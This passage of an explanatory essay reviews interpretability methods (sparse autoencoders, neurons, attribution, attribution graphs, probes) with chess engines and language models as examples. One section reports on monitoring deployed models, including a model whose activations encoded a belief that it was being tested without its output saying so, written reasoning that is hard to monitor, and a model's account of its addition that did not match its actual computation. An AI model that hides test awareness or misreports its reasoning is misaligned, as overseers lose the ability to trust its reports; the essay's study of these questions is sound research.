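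For chess, Karvonen and colleagues had found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are often rare and closely tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. This is somewhat reassuring about a king-safety feature, because no single input token shows that a king is exposed. But a random network would preserve the information that Black's king is still on e8, and in a sample of middlegames a feature that fires on this could easily be mistaken for a king-safety feature.

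Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder rather than the network. The encoder determines when each feature fires, and the decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the rebuilt activations. When they kept the decoder's directions close to random starting points, the average label score on the language model Gemma-2-2B was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

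That comparison is less damaging than it looks. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature it was originally unrelated to. The encoder was also free to learn throughout. Stricter versions did worse. With fixed directions, scores on a test of editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. But those features fired in patterns that were largely set at random, so a score of 0.7 is poor evidence that the network learned the feature.

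The same researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. The best design recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A rare concept missing from an autoencoder's dictionary may therefore still be present in the network.

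### Splitting and absorption

Autoencoders can also divide a concept in misleading ways, such as feature splitting, where a large dictionary has a separate feature for an exposed king on each square. Each narrow feature then has poor sensitivity to the broad concept, although together they may cover it well.

In feature absorption, a broad feature fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower feature covers them instead. Korznikov and colleagues list absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in 2025, among the known faults of sparse autoencoders. It occurs because training penalises feature activations, by λ times their sum. Suppose a network represents "exposed king" and "queen and knight next to the king" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the second property never occurs without the first. When both are present at strength 1, two separate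 features incur a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs exactly the same network activations at strength √2, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "exposed king" feature does not activate when a queen and knight are next to the king.

This feature misses some of the most dangerous positions, even though the network's activations still contain the exposed-king direction at full strength there. The gap exists only in the autoencoder, but a researcher who tested only the feature might mistake it for locally triggered competence in the network. Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher should check the missed positions with another method, such as a probe.

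### Goodfire's case for neurons

If the autoencoder is the problem, researchers could go back to studying neurons directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues for doing so. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, earlier started the OpenAI project that explained GPT-2 XL's neurons. By its most generous measure, that project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. From preliminary audits of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

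According to the essay, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts started with a single concept and expanded from there. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call the combination arbitrary.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and judges using these descriptions could tell passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage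 from removing the neuron. The agents could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure has the same weakness as other label scores, since random text rarely contains the cases that a neuron should respond to but doesn't. Writing new text is a more demanding test because it starts from the description. It shows that some examples of the concept activate the neuron very strongly, but not that all do.

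The sparsity result seems to conflict with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that a neuron's strongest activations account for little of its effect, but the two studies used very different networks and measurements. Oikarinen and Weng removed one neuron at a time and added up the sizes of its effects, whether helpful or harmful. Tigges and colleagues removed all the weak activations at once, so helpful and harmful effects could partly cancel.

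Researchers elsewhere have supported part of Goodfire's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, and an existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

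*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how far Goodfire's results extend. It tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token, or about 14,000, while the largest had to keep 21.5%, or about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining a single prediction by the largest model would mean working out how hundreds of thousands of them combine. For the model Goodfire tested, counting a block of neurons that is always active raises the share kept under Goodfire's own rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

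testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts the results came from, and proposed repeating the tests on gibberish, newly invented patterns and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A description that works on ordinary text could fail there, which matters a great deal if the goal is to anticipate unexpected behaviour.

Readable neurons also would not settle whether networks use superposition. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, where a single neuron fires on several unrelated concepts. A layer could contain many readable neurons and still represent other concepts, such as king safety, as directions across those neurons.

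### Reading what a deployed model is "thinking"

Laboratories now use activations to investigate models already in use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

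One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where Anthropic reports that, in its tests, the model was much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to investigate unwanted behaviour, including attacks on real computer systems. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

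Several newer tools produce words directly instead of labelling features one by one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used this method in the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts".

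The evidence such a reading must provide depends on how the laboratory uses it. If it only raises an alarm, the concept just has to be readable. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on activations as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring, below an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and human responders. A probe can be useful there even if the model never uses the information it detects, provided that somebody checks the alarms. Treating the absence of an alarm as proof of safety is far riskier, because the probe then needs high sensitivity, including to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen, and ordinary label scores don't measure that.

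Saying that Claude believed it was in a test requires evidence that the network computed this conclusion and used it. Test scenarios often look artificial, and an activation that records only the odd details might be enough for a describing model to infer that the scenario is a test. The describing model began as a copy of Claude, so it could plausibly make this inference itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so it matters that they checked the audit's findings by independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.

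An investigator checking whether a model treats a conversation as a test does not need to show that the model uses the concept of a test correctly across its range. A model that mistakes a real customer for a test may still act on that error, and the investigator would want to know. Correct use is essential when developers rely on the model's own concept of harm to keep it safe in situations they have not tested.

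## What it shows that a feature contributed to an output

A feature could fire on every exposed king and still have no effect on the network's evaluation. Attribution scores are meant to measure that effect, but they depend on what the output is compared with, and different methods make that comparison differently.

### Three formulas

Take an invented evaluator that counts the enemy pieces near a king, but only if the king is exposed:

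y = 2 × attackers × exposed + m

Here exposed is 1 if the king is exposed and 0 if not, m stands for everything else, such as material, and a higher output is better for the attacking side. With 3 attackers, an exposed king and m = 1, the output is 7.

The simplest method multiplies each activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes:

Aᵢ = aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ

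This holds everything else at its current value and assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero. The slope for exposed is 2 × 3, so exposed gets a score of 6. The slope for attackers is 2, so attackers also gets 3 × 2 = 6. With 1 for m, the scores add up to 13, although the output is 7, because the method counts the product twice. The method can also give a feature too low a score. If the output levels off after two attackers, the slope at three is zero, so attackers gets a score of zero.

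Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The baseline represents the absence of whatever the input contains, such as a black image for a network that classifies photographs. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. From a baseline of zeros, attackers and exposed get 3 each and m gets 1, for a total of 7. But if the baseline already has 3 attackers around a sheltered king, exposed gets all 6 and attackers gets 0. Both results are valid because they measure changes from different baselines.

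Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. One adds the items one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each item makes:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S of the other items, n is the number of items, and v(S) is the output when only the items in S are present. The items can be inputs, features, pieces on the board or the named terms of a hand-written evaluation. In the example, whichever of attackers and exposed is added second raises the output by 6, so each averages 3. The 32 pieces in the chess starting position have more than four billion subsets, so researchers usually have to estimate the values from a sample.

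Calculating Shapley values requires a fixed definition of "absent". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common definitions, which agree only if the items are statistically independent. The first replaces absent items with reference values. The second averages the output over realistic inputs that share the items present. In real games, exposed kings probably attract more attackers. Under the second definition, exposure would then get credit even in an evaluator that ignores it, because learning that the king is exposed raises the expected number of attackers.

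Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A claim that king safety contributed 40% of a score therefore means little unless its author names the method and the baseline.

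### Two evaluators with the same attribution

Attribution can also be exactly right and still leave the concept undetermined. Suppose a researcher finds an internal feature h in each of two evaluators, and both compute their output as

y = 2h + m

The first evaluator computes h = attackers × exposed, and the second computes h = attackers. The researcher, who doesn't know either formula, examines a position with 3 attackers, an exposed king and m = 1, then the same position with the king sheltered.

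| | Exposed king: output | Exposed king: credit to h | Sheltered king: output | Sheltered king: credit to h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = attackers × exposed | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| h = attackers | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

With a baseline of zero, all three formulas agree on these credits because the output is a simple sum in h and m. The second evaluator only counts nearby pieces, so it is right about exposed kings and wrong about sheltered ones, which is an example of locally triggered competence. If the researcher had looked only at exposed kings, the two features would have seemed identical, and "king danger" would have been a reasonable label for both.

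Scoring the inputs instead of h may reveal the difference between the evaluators, depending on the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives exposed a score of 3 in the first evaluator and 0 in the second. With a baseline that has an exposed king and no attackers, it gives attackers 6 and exposed 0 in both, so the scores no longer reveal the difference. A comparison can separate two hypotheses about a feature only if it varies what they disagree about.

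A method that gives credit only to active features also misses cases where a feature affects the output by being inactive. In the sheltered position, h is 0 in the first evaluator and gets no credit, even though the output is 1 rather than 7 because h is 0.

### Scoring pieces by their relevance to a move

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) removed pieces from the board and reran the engine, like Tang and colleagues, but to explain individual moves. They start with a position in which Stockfish 10 moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's queen and a rook. The move depends on a white knight on a4, which protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the move, but removing it makes every white move much worse, so older methods that measure the change in the position's value mark the queen as important. Removing a black pawn on c6 improves a different bishop move, which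 can mislead methods that measure the change in all the move ratings.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to correct both errors. Let Q(s,a) be the engine's value for move a in position s, let â be the move it chose, and let s′ be the position without the piece. SARFA first turns the values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the chosen move's share falls:

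P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

Removing White's queen lowers all the values by about the same amount, so the shares hardly change and Δp is small. SARFA then leaves out the chosen move, recomputes the shares of the others, and measures how far these differ before and after the removal, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. The final score combines the two parts:

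K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

If Δp is 0.6 and removing the piece leaves the relative shares of the other moves unchanged, D is 0, K is 1 and the piece scores 0.75. If removing it also changes those shares enough to raise D to 4, K falls to 0.2 and the score falls to 0.3.

Puri and colleagues tested whether the resulting maps help people by giving 15 puzzles to 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map from one of three methods.

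| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's text describes the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures. The benefit from SARFA is clearer, but it is evidence about the players more than about Stockfish, because a map computed from the correct move would hint at the solution however the engine had found the move. In a separate test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's scores separated those pieces from the rest well (0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is also limited evidence about Stockfish, because a piece that a combination depends on should matter to any engine strong enough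 to play it.

SARFA also leaves the engine's search on, so a high score for a piece defending the king may come from the search rather than from a king-safety term. Puri and colleagues list other limits, two of which matter directly for king safety. SARFA scores pieces by removing them, so it can't measure the importance of an empty square or an open file. It also removes only one piece at a time. If two pieces guard the same square and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing and both score zero, whereas Shapley values would split the credit between them.

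### Attribution maps that ignore the network

For photographs, researchers usually display attributions as a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels with the highest scores. A map that outlines a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

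Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map after the weights were randomized. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies that map by GradCAM's. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. Such a map can't show why a particular network chose a label, even if it looks sensible.

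Maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of the bird after the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero once the researchers took signs into account. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, so the input's structure strongly shapes the map. Similarly, if a chess network receives a 1 for each piece on its square and 0 elsewhere, gradient × input can highlight only occupied squares, even with random weights. A map of the pieces around a king will therefore tend to look meaningful to a chess player.

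Later work qualified these results for particular methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructed tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation did equally well, which suggests that a failure may partly reflect the task. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows only that the map depends on the weights. Gradient × activation would respond to changed weights in both of the invented evaluators above, but it would not distinguish them.

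### Attribution graphs

One way to find out what a feature such as h represents is to trace what produced it, as well as what it contributed to. Anthropic's researchers do this for language models with attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one for a given prompt as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's neuron layers. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
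2. They run the original model on the prompt and record how far the transcoder's output is from the real one at each layer and token. They add these differences back in as "error nodes".
3. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from earlier tokens, and hold them fixed. They also fix the factors that rescale activations.
4. They draw an arrow from each active feature s to each later feature t, with the strength A = aₛ × w, where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the rate at which the input to t changes with it.
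5. They remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explanation.
6. They label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

The arrows are gradient × activation scores. Holding everything from the third step fixed keeps the gradients constant, so the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its total input, without the double counting in the invented evaluator.

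The substitute's output matches the original's exactly only because the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. Without these nodes, their largest substitute for a small 18-layer model agreed with that model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so researchers cannot trace an output back past it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious code disguised with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

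Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. For example, the model answers "B" when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph traces this answer to a feature that fires after the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step works through attention. The graphs also include only active features, so they miss cases where a feature matters because it is inactive, as h is in the sheltered position.

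Because a substitute model can produce the right output through different steps from the original, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' predictions with the effects of interventions. When they removed one feature and measured the effect on another, that effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs assigned to the pair. One layer after a change to activations, the effects were similar in the substitute and the original, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test.

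### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers could check their labels most thoroughly for addition, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature fired. The graph for 36 + 59 includes the rough estimate of 92 described earlier, and shows in more detail how the model gets the last digit. For that digit, the model uses a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table. The feature fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and leads to features for sums that end in 5.

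The table entry is necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the two totals together exceed twice the threshold. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so the feature must also fire for at least one of them, though neither sums to 5. A feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the network first needs features for particular pairs of digits.

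In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got its answer. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. When they traced how the model produced the answer 95 in that conversation, they found the same parallel pathways as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The model's ability to describe carrying correctly is therefore no evidence that it adds that way.

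Interventions supported the division into pathways. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit pathway collapsed, the estimate of about 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if the last digit now came from 9 + 9. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the pathways than for the arithmetic inside them.

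Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one table, an observation that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes ends at minute 45. In the citations, the first volume of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is better evidence for a general concept than any number of ordinary sums, because the feature keeps its meaning and effect in very different contexts.

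The researchers got these results with unusually good data. When they had only passages of text to work from, they first mistook the feature for 6 and 9 for one that detects any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be much less reliable for vaguer concepts, such as subtly different kinds of refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes.

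### Tracing features in chess transformers

Two studies from 2026 apply similar tools to chess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer design used in recent Leela networks and in Maia-3, a network that predicts which move a human player of a given rating will make and gets 57.1% of them right. Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on two layers of an earlier version of Maia-3. Because each token is a square, they could see both the positions in which a feature fired and the squares it fired on. Some features that had looked meaningless became clear once they knew the square.

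Monroe and colleagues labelled the first 20 features from each layer to avoid selecting the best examples. One feature fires on an enemy king in danger of checkmate on the back rank, and another on the player's own vulnerable king in the corner, while several have no clear interpretation. These labels have the usual weaknesses of labels based on the positions that activate a feature most. Attributing a feature's activation to a square locates the vulnerable king but doesn't measure whether the feature affects the predicted move. The researchers report no interventions on the features and call their interpretability results preliminary. Maia-3 also learned from human games to reproduce human moves, including mistakes, so even a feature with a strong effect might reflect how people treat exposed kings rather than how they should.

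In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse substitutes for the attention layers as well as the neuron layers of BT4, a Leela network with 15 layers. Including attention fills the main gap in Anthropic's graphs. Each substitute has 16,384 features, about 30 of which are active on any square, and explains more than 60% of the variation in what it replaces. To decide which features matter for a move, they removed each feature's contribution from the original network and measured the change in the move's probability. The scores therefore measure effects in the original network, although the substitutes still determine what counts as a feature.

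They also checked some labels against rules a computer can apply. A feature for the opponent's knights matched its rule perfectly. Another, more complex feature was for squares where an enemy rook or queen threatens check along a half-open file. When it fired, its rule held 98.3% of the time, but it fired in only 39.5% of the cases the rule covers. Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps mostly to feature splitting. Until someone finds the features that cover the remaining cases, the result supports a claim about only some threats to the king, not the whole concept.

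Their main case is a position in which White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 solves 99.6% of one-move checkmates without search, but here its policy head gave the mating move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. The mate works because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and because a black knight blocks the rook that would otherwise defend the square. Lin and colleagues found features for both facts and intervened on each:

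- Cutting the attention from d3 to h7 in three features for the bishop's control lowered the mating move's probability to 23.35%. Reversing the features' contributions lowered it to 0.7%.
- Copying the activation of a feature for the rook's defence from the knight's square to h7, a form of activation patching, lowered it to 9.32%.

Both changes go in the direction expected from the labels. The second is especially informative because it adds false information, that the rook defends h7, and the network responds as it should if that were true. In this position, at least, BT4 uses information about whether h7 is defended.

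The explanation for the network's hesitation is less well supported. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%, and removing the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues infer that BT4 overvalues the pawn's defensive role and misses the win because it rates its current position as good enough. But removing a pawn detector is close to removing the pawn, so the similar figures confirm what the feature detects without explaining why the pawn matters. Experiments on the proposed intermediate steps had much smaller effects. The pawn's protection of the queen partly drives a feature for queen exchanges, but reversing that feature raised the mating move's probability by only 3.62%. Marking g7 as open to a rook's attack lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture from 35.78% to 32.58%. These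 steps may be part of the explanation, but on this evidence they account for little of the rise of more than 60 percentage points that followed removing the pawn.

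## Reading hand-written chess terms from AlphaZero's activations

Lin and colleagues started with the features of a chess network and then looked for words to describe them. A probe starts instead with a concept the researcher has chosen. McGrath and colleagues established this approach for chess in a study posted in 2021 and published in 2022. They took the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, including king safety, and tested how well they could read each one from AlphaZero's network.

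In their study, a concept is a function c that assigns a number to every position. Some concepts are yes-or-no. "Bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others, such as mobility or Stockfish's total score, take a range of values. "King safety" means whatever Stockfish 8 computes under that name. The researchers also wrote code for 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a pawn is pinned to the king.

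### The probe and its score

AlphaZero's network passes a position s through 20 blocks, each of which McGrath and colleagues count as a layer. Let z be the activations after one of these layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w · z + b

Training chooses w and b to minimise

average of (g(z) − c(s))² + λ‖w‖₁

The probe's training loss adds the squared error to a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, so the probe uses only a limited number of activations. AlphaZero's weights stay fixed. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also converts its weighted sum of activations into a probability.

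The researchers took the positions from 100,000 human games picked at random from the ChessBase archive. They used 100,000 positions to train each probe, 30,000 to choose λ and 30,000 to test the result. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the positive and negative examples, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for the rarer concepts.

They scored the other probes by the coefficient of determination,

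r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value and the sums run over the test positions. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. At an r² of 0.75, the average squared error is a quarter of the concept's variance, so the typical error is half a standard deviation. If Stockfish's scores had a standard deviation of two pawns, such a probe would typically miss by about one pawn. For yes-or-no concepts the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing gives 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

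### Why a later layer can be easier to read than the board

Every concept in the study can be computed from the board, and the network can't add information about the position beyond what the board contains. A linear probe on the tenth layer can still do much better than one on the board, because the probe can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, while the layers before it can compute nonlinear combinations.

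Take positions in which each side has one bishop, and suppose we want to know whether the bishops stand on squares of opposite colours. Let x be 1 if White's bishop is on a light square and y be 1 if Black's is. The bishops are on opposite colours when

c = x + y − 2xy

equals 1. If all four combinations are equally common, neither x nor y alone is any guide to c, and the best linear probe on x and y predicts ½ every time, for an r² of 0. If a layer of the network computes the product xy, then c becomes a simple sum of three activations and the r² rises to 1. The layer contains no new information about the bishops, but it has done the part of the work that the probe can't do. McGrath and colleagues cite a formal version of this idea, called predictive V-information, which measures how much an observer with limited abilities can extract. For an observer restricted to linear functions, it is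 proportional to the r² of the best such function.

The important measure is therefore how much a probe gains over simpler baselines. McGrath and colleagues compared each score with that of a probe on the raw input, which shows how much a probe can read directly from the board. They also probed the network before training, with random weights. A random network already mixes its inputs in many ways, and some of those mixtures may happen to help the probe.

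In a third check, they gave the probes random labels to predict, and the scores were zero everywhere. If every position gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new positions, however powerful it is. So the check could expose a mistake in the procedure, but it couldn't show how much of a concept a probe could work out for itself. Using linear probes is a better safeguard against that problem.

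### What became readable, and where

For most concepts, probe scores were low on the raw input and in the untrained network. In many cases they stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. Within the trained network, scores rose over the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. For Stockfish's total score, a probe on the tenth layer had an r² above 0.75 after 64,000 training steps.

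Each block adds its result to the activations it received, so whatever an early block computes passes on to later ones unless something overwrites it. The plateau could therefore appear even if later layers don't use the concept. McGrath and colleagues conclude only that the computation relevant to their concepts happens early, and that later blocks either select moves or compute something not on their list. When they broke the activations into recurring components without using any list of concepts, most of the components in later layers remained unexplained.

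Two of Stockfish's terms, threats and material imbalance, became readable in early layers and less so in later ones. (Imbalance adjusts the value of pieces according to which other pieces are on the board.) The match with the threats term also weakened late in training, as AlphaZero grew stronger. This fall in r² doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaZero lost knowledge, because r² measures agreement with Stockfish 8's formula. It would also fall if AlphaZero learned to judge threats better than the formula does.

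Some pawn concepts never became readable. AlphaZero may still use them but represent them in a form that a linear probe can't read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes did.

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, found an even clearer gap between playing strength and readability. They repeated the method on networks that learned chess by self-play on small boards. Their 4×5 network learned to draw almost every game, which is the correct result on that board, but whether its king was in check was only weakly readable throughout training. In their larger 6×6 network, by contrast, probes could detect a material advantage and an available checkmate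 before training began. They attribute this to the network's size and to connections that carry the input forward. If they had probed only the finished network, they might have concluded that both concepts became readable because of training.

### Positions in which Black could lose the queen

McGrath and colleagues also looked at where the probe for Stockfish's total score failed. They took the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors for the probe on the tenth layer of the fully trained network. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

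Their explanation is that the two evaluations are used differently. Stockfish extends its search when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function rarely has to score a position in the middle of an exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop there, so its network has to account for the next capture. The probe learned from ordinary positions which activations go with a high score for White. In the 12 outliers, those activations may already have reflected the loss of the queen, while Stockfish's formula still counted the queen.

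If so, these errors come from a weakness in the label, and AlphaZero's network evaluated the positions more accurately. McGrath and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. The network could produce the same errors by giving a lower value to any queen under attack, without working out what follows the capture. They chose the 12 positions by the size of the error, so these cases don't show how often the network treats a hanging queen this way. A different concept, whether the opponent is threatening checkmate in one move, provides some further evidence that the network looks ahead. The concept's readability kept rising through the whole network instead of levelling off.

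### Which terms predict AlphaZero's evaluation

To see how the concepts relate to the value head's prediction v, McGrath and colleagues left out the activations altogether and tried to predict v from the concepts themselves:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1, as the value head's final step does. The first version used only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, such as about five pawns for a rook.

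They then used six of Stockfish's broader terms, dividing each by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. The weights for material and space were distinguishable from zero after 2,000 training steps, and those for king safety, threats and mobility only after 8,000. The latter three weights grew substantially from about 32,000 steps, when those terms also became much easier to read from the activations. Imbalance received a small weight that soon fell back to about zero, which is consistent with the probes' failure to read it from the last layer before the output heads.

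Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, saw the same order when he compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. He had not yet seen the other results. The version from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik thought the main difference was that the later version better understood king safety in positions with unequal material. The version from 128,000 steps seemed to him much better still at judging which attacks would succeed. However, these games tested AlphaZero as a whole, so some of the improvement may have come through its search.

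The regression shows that AlphaZero's predictions vary with Stockfish's king-safety score when the other five terms stay the same. This is evidence that something related to king safety affects the output. The regression doesn't show that the value head relies on the activations the probe uses to predict king safety, because it doesn't include those activations. It also can't separate king safety from anything outside the six terms that tends to vary with it.

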